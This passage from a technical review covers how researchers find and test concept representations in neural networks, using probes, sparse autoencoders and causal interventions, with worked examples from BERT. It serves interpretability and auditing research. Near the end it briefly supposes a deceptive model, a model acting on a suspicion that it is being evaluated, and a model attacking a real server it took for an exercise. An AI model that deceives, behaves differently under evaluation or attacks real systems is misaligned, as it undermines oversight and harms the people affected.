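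Accidental cues make bad proxies. Researchers have named the problem of networks that rely on them after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language. Boge is more interested in the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", in which a network succeeds by picking up a real, general pattern for which people have no concept. In January 2020, a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, remarked that AlphaFold had made it easier to predict a protein's structure from its sequence but had not directly improved anyone's understanding of how the two are related. Its successor, AlphaFold2, predicts the structure of many proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure it. A person looking for human concepts inside such a network might find only poor matches and wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing general. Once someone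 has found a machine's concepts, people can sometimes learn them, as chess players have done with AlphaZero.

One objection is that people's concepts fail too. A child who can't add negative numbers has partly learned addition, and it isn't obvious why a network with a similar gap should have only a proxy. Boge answers that the kind of failure matters, and so does the flexible way people's concepts get their meaning, which sometimes depends on conscious experience. The appeal to experience is little help to an auditor, who wants to know when a state will stop tracking danger, not whether the model feels anything. The appeal to failures is more useful because others can check it. As a state matches the human concept on more cases, strange as well as familiar, there is less reason to call it a proxy.

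The philosopher Patrick Butlin takes a different approach in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021). He draws on social externalism, the view that people can share a concept they have only partly mastered. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because they use the word as others do and rely on experts to say which trees it applies to. Butlin argues that a chatbot could share human concepts in the same way, despite having no senses, if it performs tasks that concern the world outside the text. A language model that only predicts text would not qualify, because all its tasks are about language. If Butlin is right, a chatbot that confuses elms with beeches may be wrong about elms, as a person would be, rather than have a private concept that covers both trees. His argument concerns what the chatbot's words mean, so researchers still need a way to find which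 activations represent the concept.

### Starting from human examples

One approach is to choose a concept and look for it. Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) explains them with the example of stripes. Researchers train a linear probe to distinguish between an image classifier's activations for pictures with and without stripes. The concept activation vector *v* is the probe's direction, which points towards the striped side.

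What Kim and colleagues added was a score for how the concept bears on a class, such as "zebra". For each zebra picture, with activation *h*, they asked whether a small step along *v* would make the answer "zebra" more likely:

*S* = [log *p*(zebra | *h* + ε*v*) − log *p*(zebra | *h*)] / ε, for a very small ε

score = (number of zebra pictures with *S* > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

*S* equals *g*·*v*, where *g* is the gradient, a list of how fast the log-probability of "zebra" rises as each number in the activation increases. Suppose each activation has two numbers, *v* is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradients for four zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, −0.5), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). Then *S* is 2.0, 0.2, 1.0 and −1.0. It is positive for three of the four pictures, so the score is 0.75.

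The score counts only directions, not sizes, so the picture with 0.2 adds as much to it as the one with 2.0. A high score for stripes also means little until researchers compare it with the scores of random vectors. If the gradients for all zebra pictures point roughly the same way, a random vector may well score 0 or 1 too.

Kim and colleagues used the method to show that one classifier associated aprons with women. The method's weak point is its choice of examples. Freiesleben describes a set in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The vector that separates basketballs from everything else may then represent *orange*, and the score would not reveal this. Adding oranges and basketballs in other colours solves this problem, but researchers can only correct for confusions they have thought of.

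In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues removed some of the guesswork in choosing which concepts to test. They cut the pictures from one class into segments, had a program cluster the segments, and then looked at the clusters. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reports that this approach indicated that players' jerseys mattered more than the ball for recognising basketball. Few people would have put jerseys first on a list of concepts to test, and nobody can collect examples of a concept that people don't have.

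### Starting from the model

Sparse autoencoders start with the activations and leave the naming until later. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rebuild another model's activations from a few items in a long learned list. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a common version, which in the present notation is

*z* = TopK(ReLU(*W*(*h* − *b*)))

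*ĥ* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

The encoder, *W*, computes a strength for every item on the list. ReLU replaces negative strengths with zero, and TopK keeps only the *k* largest. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength by its direction *d*, then adds up the results and a fixed offset *b*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and the directions to make the rebuilt activation *ĥ* as close as possible to the original *h*. The list is usually at least twice as long as the activation, and sometimes more than a hundred times as long.

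Suppose the activation is again (3, 4) and the list contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). With *b* = 0 and an encoder that multiplies the activation by each direction, the strengths are 3, 4 and 5. If *k* = 1, only the 5 is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4) exactly. The activation (3, 5) is rebuilt less accurately, as (3.48, 4.64), because it isn't a multiple of any single direction in the list. Researchers hope that the best way to rebuild millions of activations from a few items each is to give every concept the model uses its own item. The training objective doesn't refer to concepts, so whether this holds depends on how the model arranges its information.

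The items are numbered but not named. To label them, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate an item most strongly and ask another model what these have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for instance, gave GPT-5.5 the 25 training images that activated each feature most strongly and asked it to describe the shared pattern. Models that put activations into words (covered in a later section) can also describe a feature's direction without any examples, as *explaining sae features with foreign natural language* reports.

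Such a label can be too broad even when the feature is a good one. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to grade labels, with instructions that warn against words like "things" and "important words" and against long lists of loosely related items. The model must also reject features whose marked words are unrelated, even if the surrounding texts look alike. This rule catches a common mistake, in which the label describes the topic of the examples instead of what activates the feature.

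A label can also be too narrow. If the 25 images that most strongly activate a stripes feature all show zebras, the label will probably be "zebras", because the labeller will never see the deckchairs and barcodes that activate it more weakly. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents the label "Reference to Number 21" as a sign of how fine-grained features can be. That label may be exactly right, but testing the feature on "twenty-one", "22" and "1921" would show whether it stands for a number, a range of numbers or two characters.

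Another label from the same work, "Rosetta & Rose Entities", may be wrong. The examples are a sentence about translation software called Rosetta and one about a pupil at Rosemont Elementary. The program and the school have little in common except that their names begin with "Rose". The label describes a category of things, but the feature may respond to spelling. If so, it should also respond to "rosemary".

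### Looking for concepts that are known to be there

When researchers apply these methods to a large model, they have no known answers to check the results against. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, built a dataset that provides them. They used grammar rules to generate about 382,000 training sentences and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment, and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also deliberately correlate two concepts, for example by including extra science sentences with positive sentiment. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested whether probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder could recover the labels.

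For each value of each concept, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature whose strength correlated best with the label, and averaged the correlations. Probes did much better than sparse autoencoders unless the correlation between concepts in the training data was above about 0.9. This is unsurprising, since the probes were trained on the labels. They conclude that anyone who knows in advance which concept they want should use a method that learns from labelled examples.

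They also found why the sparse autoencoders fell short. Most features responded to only one of the concepts, but each concept was split across many features, and it generally took about 10 of them to recover as much information about a concept as the full set contained. A feature that activates only for past-tense sentences may be correctly labelled "past tense" and still fail to activate for most past-tense sentences. ResNet's 37 airplane units showed the same pattern. An auditor who watches one well-labelled feature may therefore miss a concept that is active in several others.

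Steering with clean features also changed concepts other than the intended one. Mueller and colleagues steered with the best feature for each concept and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed. The intended concept moved in the right direction, but the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. The effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the other concepts averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects weren't caused by features interfering with one another.

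The choice of features may explain part of this. Mueller and colleagues selected features that detect a concept in the input, and they cite Arad and colleagues' finding that such features hardly ever control the concept in the output. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text and involved only four concepts, but that should have made the task easier. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that a feature's label describes what steering with it will do.

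Probes have a related problem, which Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, bring out by asking what is left over. They define a concept as a set of possible values, such as 28 professions or two genders. A method then picks out a subspace, meaning one or more directions, that is supposed to hold the concept. The researchers train new probes on the subspace and on everything outside it, which gives four measures:

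| Measure | What it tests | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | How well a probe reads the concept inside the subspace | High |
| Leakage | How well a probe reads the concept outside the subspace | Low |
| Purity | How badly a probe reads another concept inside the subspace | High |
| Interference | How badly a probe reads the other concept once the subspace is gone | Low |

They tried this on BERT's activations for short biographies. An ordinary linear probe and LEACE, a concept-erasure method, each found a gender subspace with the best possible retention. But the probe's subspace leaked badly, so gender could still be read from the rest of the activation after removing it, while almost nothing leaked from LEACE's. Because the two methods found different subspaces that held the same information, speaking of "the" gender direction in BERT, or drawing conclusions from its angle to another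 direction, is risky. Naowarat and colleagues recommend doing so only after checking that little of the concept lies outside the subspace.

The profession subspaces also contained some information about gender. This could be a fault of the methods, or it could be accurate, because profession and gender may be connected in the model as they are in the biographies. Naowarat and colleagues note that no method can separate concepts that are fundamentally entangled.

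Their experiments on speech test generality more directly. The researchers looked for two concepts in HuBERT, a model that processes recorded speech: which of 39 speech sounds is being made, and who is speaking. They estimated the subspaces from 40 speakers and tested them on 40 others. The better methods found a subspace for speech sounds that worked well on the new speakers, but no method did so for speaker identity. Even LEACE, which guarantees zero leakage on the data used to fit it, leaked substantially on the new speakers. Using 1,172 speakers improved the results only a little. Adding more dimensions helped further but let information about speech sounds into the subspace. The set of speech sounds is fixed, but the number of possible speakers is unlimited, so a subspace that separates 40 voices may capture only the differences among those voices. Many concepts that matter to auditors,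 such as deception, are probably more like speaker identity, because new cases keep appearing.

The design of a sparse autoencoder strongly affects which concepts it finds. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) connect each design with assumptions about how concepts are arranged in a model. A design whose assumptions don't fit can miss a concept. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), researchers compared six designs in a setting where they knew the true components. On a score where 1 is perfect recovery, the best design reached 0.98, the standard ReLU design 0.78, the TopK design (whose formula appears above) 0.61, and the worst 0.03. The TopK design also produced noticeably different lists of features when the researchers retrained it from another random start. A feature that appears in only one run is weak evidence for a concept in the model.

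In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that sparse autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that they are especially good at discovering unknown ones. On that view, Mueller and colleagues' contest favoured probes because it tested only concepts that the researchers had already named. Someone auditing a model could use a sparse autoencoder to suggest a concept that nobody had thought of, collect new examples that separate it from the obvious surface cues, and train a probe on them. If the probe fails, the label was probably wrong. A successful probe shows that the concept is at least readable from the model's activations, and the auditor can then test whether the model's performance depends on it.

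## Testing whether a representation matters to a task

To test whether a model's performance depends on a concept, researchers have to choose an intervention and decide in advance which change in the output would count as evidence. Harding's framework takes conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and defines how to check each one with probes and interventions. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

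### Dividing the model

In the framework, a system *S* performs a task *D*. A task is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For example, the inputs might be sentences with a missing verb, and the measure might be the probability that the model gives to the correct verb form. Researchers divide the system at some layer, as Harding does with BERT:

input *s* → upstream part → activation *h*(*s*) → downstream part → output *S*(*s*)

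In a transformer, *h*(*s*) could be the residual stream at one layer and position. Running all the task's inputs through the system gives a set of activations, *h*(*D*), which Harding calls a pattern of activations. The property *Z* is a set of labels, such as "singular" and "plural", and each input has a true label. (Strictly, it has a true probability for each label, which allows for ambiguous inputs.)

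The pattern *h*(*D*) represents *Z* if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about *Z*.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: an activation *h*(*s*) could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input in the task.

### A lower bound on information

To test for Information, researchers train a probe on some of the inputs and see how well it does on the rest. A successful probe guarantees a minimum amount of mutual information, which in this notation is

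*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

The first term depends only on how common each label is. Nobody can compute the second directly, because nobody knows the true probability of each label given each activation. A probe supplies estimates of those probabilities. Its average loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct label. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this loss into two parts:

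cross-entropy = *H*(*Z* | *h*) + average KL(true probabilities ‖ probe's probabilities)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least as large as *H*(*Z* | *h*), and therefore

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − cross-entropy

Suppose half the sentences have a singular subject and half a plural one, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe's cross-entropy is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number. A better probe might raise this bound. A high loss alone doesn't show whether the activations lack the information or the probe is poor at extracting it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with a similar breakdown of probe loss.

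Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers measuring information should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They also show that such a measurement establishes little. If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle work out the sentence from BERT's activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. In their experiments, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate of information about word class than the word's identity alone in only five of eleven languages. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes the related point that, in a deterministic model, researchers should ask how the model organises and uses information already in the input. The Information criterion is therefore easy to meet, and a claim about representation depends mostly on the Use criterion.

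### What counts as use

The idea behind the Use criterion is that the output would be worse if the activation carried less information about the property but were otherwise the same. Both parts of this counterfactual are hard to make precise.

One problem is that mutual information belongs to a whole pattern of activations. A single activation is a constant, and a constant can't reduce anyone's uncertainty. Harding therefore defines the information in one activation relative to a probe, as the certainty of the probe's prediction:

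information in *h*(*s*) relative to probe *g* = −*H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

This measure of information is highest when the probe gives one label a probability of 1, and lowest when it gives all labels the same probability. It doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a probe that gives the wrong label a probability of 1 scores as high as one that gives the right label a probability of 1.

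Another problem is that researchers don't know how the downstream part extracts the property. If it consisted of a probe followed by further computation, they could simply change the probe's prediction. In fact it handles many properties at once in the same sums. Harding's solution is to use probes as stand-ins. Let *G* be the set of probes that are plausible models of how the downstream part could extract the property. An intervention *a*, which replaces *h*(*s*) with *a*(*h*(*s*)), meets the *ablate condition* if

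*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*))) for every successful probe *g* in *G*

In other words, every plausible probe becomes less certain. The *control condition* covers the other properties. For a property *Y*, it requires that

KL(*g*ᵧ(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*ᵧ(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0 for every successful and plausible probe *g*ᵧ

so that probes for *Y* make almost the same predictions as before. An *ablate intervention* meets the ablate condition for *Z* and the control condition for every other property. The system uses the information about *Z* on input *s* if an ablate intervention makes the output worse "in an expected way".

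A referee suggested an example that explains this last phrase. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention on number changes this to 50% each, the model no longer distinguishes singular from plural, as the researchers intended. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its score on the task may also fall, but it still makes that distinction. Harding treats such an unexpected change as a sign that the intervention disturbed some other property, presumably tense in this case.

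### An invented example

The sentence in this example comes from Harding, but all the numbers are invented. BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us." The correct verb is "waves" because the subject is "man", even though the plural noun "children" is closer to the gap. Researchers suspect that the activation at the gap represents whether the subject is singular or plural, and that BERT uses this information to choose the verb. They train one probe to identify whether the subject is singular or plural and another, the syntax probe, to identify which noun is the subject. They then edit the activation.

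| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number probe: singular / plural | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Entropy of the number probe's prediction | 0.29 bits | 1 bit |
| Syntax probe: "man" / "children" | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.96 / 0.04 |
| BERT's output: "waves" / "wave" | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.48 |

The last row compares only the two forms of the verb. The first entropy is

*H* = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

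It rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two labels, so the edit meets the ablate condition for this probe. The syntax probe's predictions diverge by only about 0.002 bits, so the edit also meets the control condition for the only other property the researchers checked. The probability of "waves" falls to about that of "wave", as it should if information about number is lost. This is evidence that BERT uses information about number when it processes this sentence.

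Suppose the edit had also moved the syntax probe to 0.50 / 0.50, a divergence of about 0.81 bits. BERT's output could have been the same, because the two verb forms would also become about equally likely if the activation no longer indicated whether "man" or "children" was the subject. The researchers would therefore need the syntax probe to distinguish this case from the one in the table.

The probability of "waves" may also stay at 0.90. In that case, BERT may not use the information at all, or a later layer may retrieve the grammatical number again from the activation at "man". Davies and Khakzar report that probes can often recover a property in later layers after researchers have removed it from an earlier one.

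### Correcting a mistake

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. If the activations carry no information about the subject's number, they can't misrepresent it. In misrepresentation, the activations do carry this information, but on a particular input the downstream part treats a singular subject as plural, or a plural subject as singular.

To test for this, researchers push the activation towards a label of their choice. If *q* is the target, an intervention meets the *modify condition* when

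KL(*q* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < KL(*q* ‖ *g*(*h*(*s*))) for every successful probe *g* in *G*

so that every plausible probe moves closer to the target. A *modify intervention* also meets the control condition for all other properties. If the target is the true label, Harding calls it a *correct intervention*. The activation misrepresents *Z* if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

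Suppose BERT ranks "wave" above "waves" in the sentence "The man with the three noisy children ___ at us", and the number probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.2. When the target is "singular", the divergence is −log₂ of this probability, or 2.3 bits. An edit that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the divergence to 0.15 bits. If BERT then ranks "waves" higher, the activation had misrepresented the subject as plural. If BERT still ranks "wave" higher, correcting the number at this point was not enough, and the explanation fails for this activation. If the probe had initially given "singular" a probability of 0.95, there would have been almost nothing to correct, and researchers would have to look for the mistake elsewhere.

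A seemingly simpler method is to copy the activation from a similar sentence that BERT gets right, such as "The man with the dog ___ at us." Researchers often make this kind of swap, and it works well when they can find two inputs that differ in only one property. Harding objects that it assumes part of what it should test, because researchers must already know that the borrowed activation represents number correctly and represents everything else as the original does. Models often respond differently to inputs that look alike to people, so the similarity of the two sentences doesn't guarantee either. The swap shows what BERT would do with an activation from another case, which may not be what it would do with a corrected one.

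### Which probes resemble the model?

These definitions all depend on *G*, the set of plausible probes, and Harding calls exactly which probes belong in it an open problem. She proposes two provisional rules. The probes should be linear, because there is evidence that even highly nonlinear networks often extract information linearly. The set should also exclude any probe if a smaller one of the same kind does at least as well.

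These rules are for probes that stand in for the rest of the model, which should be able to do only what the model itself could plausibly do. They don't conflict with the advice of Pimentel and colleagues to use the most accurate probe, however complex, because that advice is for measuring how much information exists. Control tasks, in which a probe has to learn random labels, are useful for the same reason. The later layers presumably don't work by memorising a separate label for every word, so a probe that can do so is a bad stand-in for them, even if it measures information very well.

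If *G* leaves out the kind of extraction that the model uses, the ablate condition is too easy to meet. Iterative null space projection, a common method of ablation, trains a linear probe, removes the directions it uses, and repeats until no linear probe works. A nonlinear probe can sometimes still read the property afterwards. If the downstream part can too, the output won't change, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the property didn't matter.

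Yetman compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult may also succeed where a child fails. Similarly, a simple probe's success is good evidence that a large model could use the information, but its failure is poor evidence that the model could not. Harding therefore suggests training several probes for each property and treating them as a sample from *G*. A simpler alternative, from Tucker and colleagues, is to blank out random parts of the activation while training a probe, so that it learns to find the information wherever the activation holds a copy.

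*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) instead computes edits without a trained probe, using the gradient of the model's own output layer. This gradient shows how changes to the activation would affect the next token. The resulting edits are closer to what the model computes. But the gradient measures effects only on tokens, so researchers still need an argument that an edit favouring "wave" over "waves" has changed how the model represents the subject's number and not just its choice of word.

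### Keeping everything else the same

Researchers can't train a probe for every other property, so they have to control for a finite list. Harding recommends a long one, since probes take little compute to train and an unnecessary control does no harm. The list should include any property that appears in a plausible rival explanation, whether the explanation comes from an expert on the subject or from the model itself. People may have no word for some relevant properties. As a partial safeguard against these, researchers can choose the smallest edit that makes the intended change.

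The ablate condition allows quite small edits, because it requires only that the probes become less certain. Iterative null space projection goes further and makes linear probes completely uncertain, which increases the risk of disturbing other properties. Some disturbance is unavoidable when an activation carries information about more properties than it has numbers, because the directions for different properties then have to overlap. Harding suggests building the control condition into the search for an edit. Starting from the original activation *h*, a program looks for an edited activation *h′* that makes the following sum small:

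CE(target, *g*(*h′*)) + λ₁ CE(*g*₁(*h*), *g*₁(*h′*)) + λ₂ CE(*g*₂(*h*), *g*₂(*h′*)) + …

Here CE is the cross-entropy, *g* is the probe for the property that researchers want to change, and *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are probes for properties that should stay the same. The first term pushes *g*'s prediction towards the target label. The other terms penalise changes in the other probes' predictions, and the λs set the weight given to each property.

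Another problem with removing a property altogether is that it can put the model in a state that hardly any normal sentence would produce. The edit in the table left the number probe at 0.50 / 0.50, but every English subject is either singular or plural. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, suggest that this may be why methods that remove a property were less reliable in their tests than methods that replace one value with another. They also found that every method involved a trade-off between changing a property thoroughly and leaving others alone. In the agreement example, an edit from singular to plural would be a better test than the ablation, because it has a natural counterpart in "The men with the children" and we can make a sharper prediction, that BERT will now prefer "wave".

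Some side effects are inevitable, so researchers need to know how many are too many. Harding suggests comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) also requires comparisons with no edit and with edits towards the wrong target. In the agreement example, an edit aimed at tense would have the wrong target, since it should not make "wave" more likely than "waves".

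Correlated properties are harder to separate. In most sentences the subject and the noun nearest the verb have the same number, so a probe trained on ordinary text may fail to distinguish the subject's number from the other noun's. Researchers can limit this problem by testing on sentences like Harding's, where the two nouns differ in number. But if removing either of two properties has the same effect, the test can't show which one was responsible, as Davies and Khakzar point out. Harding accepts that there may sometimes be no fact about which of two closely correlated properties the activations represent. Removing information can also damage the model's general abilities. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a case in which researchers could read information from a model but found no edit that removed it without wider damage.

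The distance between the activation and the output also matters, because after an edit in an early layer, many later layers can compensate for it or amplify its side effects. Harding suggests looking at how the edit changes each later layer's provisional prediction, which researchers can get by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activation.

Compensation is a problem because a state can play a causal role even though removing it changes nothing. Yetman gives the example of a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. Either one alone would have burned it down. Researchers can rerun a model on the same input and remove one candidate cause at a time, but to show that two states compensate for each other, they also have to remove both at once. If they only remove each state separately and nothing changes, it could also be that neither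 state mattered.

Real experiments meet these conditions only approximately, so Harding treats the evidence for a representation as a matter of degree. How much evidence is enough depends on what the explanation is for.

### Relevant to which task?

A result like the one in the table holds for a particular task, and changing either the inputs or the measure can reverse it. If the inputs are sentences like "The man with the children will ___ at us", the correct verb is "wave" whether the subject is singular or plural, so ablating number should make no difference. If the original inputs are kept but the measure only checks whether BERT produces a verb, the same ablation will change BERT's output without lowering its score. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that number matters for choosing the right verb form in sentences like those it tested.

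Harding accepts this relativity on purpose. By stipulating the task, she can leave aside whether a model's states mean anything independently of people's interpretations. Researchers can also choose a task that the model wasn't trained on, for instance by asking what explains GPT-3's handling of pronouns. Whether training or selection should determine a model's real tasks is a question for theories of content.

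Choosing a measure is easier for grammar than for beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), by Herrmann and Levinstein, illustrates the easy case with the word "People". If researchers change its representation from plural to singular, the model should give "is" a higher probability. For beliefs, they imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If an edit makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. But this prediction depends on the assumption that the model is trying to help. Honest and deceptive systems would both do better with true beliefs but would act on them differently. Testing whether a model uses its suspicion of being evaluated raises the same problem, because the expected effect of removing the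 suspicion depends on what the model would do without it.

Yetman thinks that Harding gives up too much by making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it also explains how they get between any other two points in the city. Likewise, if a model represents something, that fact should help explain its behaviour in every task where the thing is relevant. Yetman therefore ties representation to all behaviour that concerns a feature of the world, and none of the four conditions listed earlier (information, exploitability, robust behaviour and a causal role) is specific to a particular task. Exploitability means that the system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that fits what the state is about. Exploiting the information only has to enable the behaviour, because a state's effects always depend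 on the process that uses it. Yetman doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary. They cover more than Harding's, which concern properties of inputs, because the feature can be an object or a proposition.

These conditions probably do not avoid relativity altogether, because someone has to decide which changes in circumstances the behaviour must survive to count as robust. One of Yetman's own examples shows this. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that BERT, when classifying whether one sentence follows from another, often outputs "yes" if the first contains all the words of the second. This rule works on many common test sets but fails on one that researchers designed to expose it. According to Yetman, whether BERT's use of the rule gives it robust behaviour depends partly on the task and the environment.

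The disagreement is therefore mainly about how wide the range of tasks should be. Harding's definitions can be applied to many tasks in turn, and if a state matters in many different ones, there is good reason to call it a representation in Yetman's more general sense. Concluding that a state doesn't matter is riskier. Even if ablating it has no effect on any prompt in a safety test, it may still matter in situations the test left out, so an auditor should say which tasks the result covers.

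### Does a representation have to be able to go wrong?

Yetman's list contains nothing like Harding's Misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, often to correct the failures. Showing that a model uses information about grammatical number helps explain why it usually gets verbs right. To explain a particular mistake, researchers may need to say that the model misrepresented the subject's number.

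Yetman disagrees, arguing that neither correct nor incorrect representations explain success or failure on their own. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably fail, but they still have a map. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, but nobody can know something untrue, so requiring that representations be able to go wrong would seem to exclude knowledge.

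Harding's test gives the right answer for the misused map. The map has nothing to correct, so the failure must come from how the driver uses it. The test does less well with the highway map. Correcting its side streets would not improve highway driving, so by the formal definition the map doesn't misrepresent them for that task, although it is plainly wrong about them. Harding says in the same paper that processing an input under a wrong label usually makes performance worse, but not always, so the definition is narrower than the idea behind it. The definition can also fail when two mistakes cancel out. If a map is a mirror image of the city and the driver always turns the opposite way from what it shows, correcting only the map will get the driver lost.

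Herrmann and Levinstein also leave the criterion out, but for a different reason. They consider it redundant for their purposes, because a model that represents whether claims are true could always represent a false claim as true. Similarly, if an edit can switch BERT from treating a subject as singular to treating it as plural, BERT's state could also represent a singular subject as plural. A state that passes a demanding version of the Use test can therefore usually misrepresent, so a separate criterion excludes little.

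The correct intervention is still useful for testing explanations of particular mistakes. Suppose an investigator thinks that a model attacked a real server because it took the server to be part of an exercise. If correcting that state stops the attack, the explanation has passed a serious test. If the model attacks anyway, Harding's definition implies that the state did not misrepresent the server. A more natural description is that the model may well have been wrong about the server, but correcting this mistake would not have prevented the attack.

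## What experiments show about decoding, use and meaning

Harding's tests are reliable only if the probe reads the intended property and the edit works through the route that the model normally uses. Researchers have been checking both assumptions since at least 2019, and both often fail.

### Early warnings

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes for part of speech on ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly and a small neural network 97.3%. Hewitt and Liang then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and retrained the probes. The neural network still got 92.8% right, against 71.2% for the linear probe. Since a probe can learn random tags only by memorising them, the neural network's success on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Such controls can also change conclusions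 about where a model holds information. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but it also memorised random tags better there, perhaps because words are easier to tell apart in the first layer.

Pimentel and colleagues object that these control tasks are unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy is a lookup table. Researchers still use control tasks, but they can design them to test for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let the model recover the answer. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled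 the labels among states from the same position, all 50 probes did worse than on the real labels, so they were using information other than position.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can decode from it. The study removed properties from BERT's last layer with iterative null space projection and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word at each position. For comparison, it also removed the same number of random directions.

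| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words correct before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named thing | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

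A probe could tell where phrases start, but removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. An earlier layer may already have used it. The result also depends on the set-up, since removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when BERT had to guess hidden words. Removing grammatical relations caused a large drop, but the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

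Interventions can mislead even when they work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied edits that copy one direction *v* (of length 1) from the activation for prompt A to the activation for prompt B:

*h*(patched) = *h*(B) + (*h*(A)·*v* − *h*(B)·*v*) *v*

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks a concept, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0 in normal use. Prompt A gives (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). If *v* points along (1, 1), replacing B's component along *v* with A's gives (0, 1). The output changes as if the model had used the concept, but only because the edit set the second number to 1. Copying A's whole activation into B would have revealed this, because the second number would stay at 0 and the output would not change.

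Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real model that had to complete sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". The direction seemed to encode the order of the names, although it lay in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up under further tests. They had reason to look there because researchers had already traced how information about the names moves through the model.

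### Matching claims to evidence

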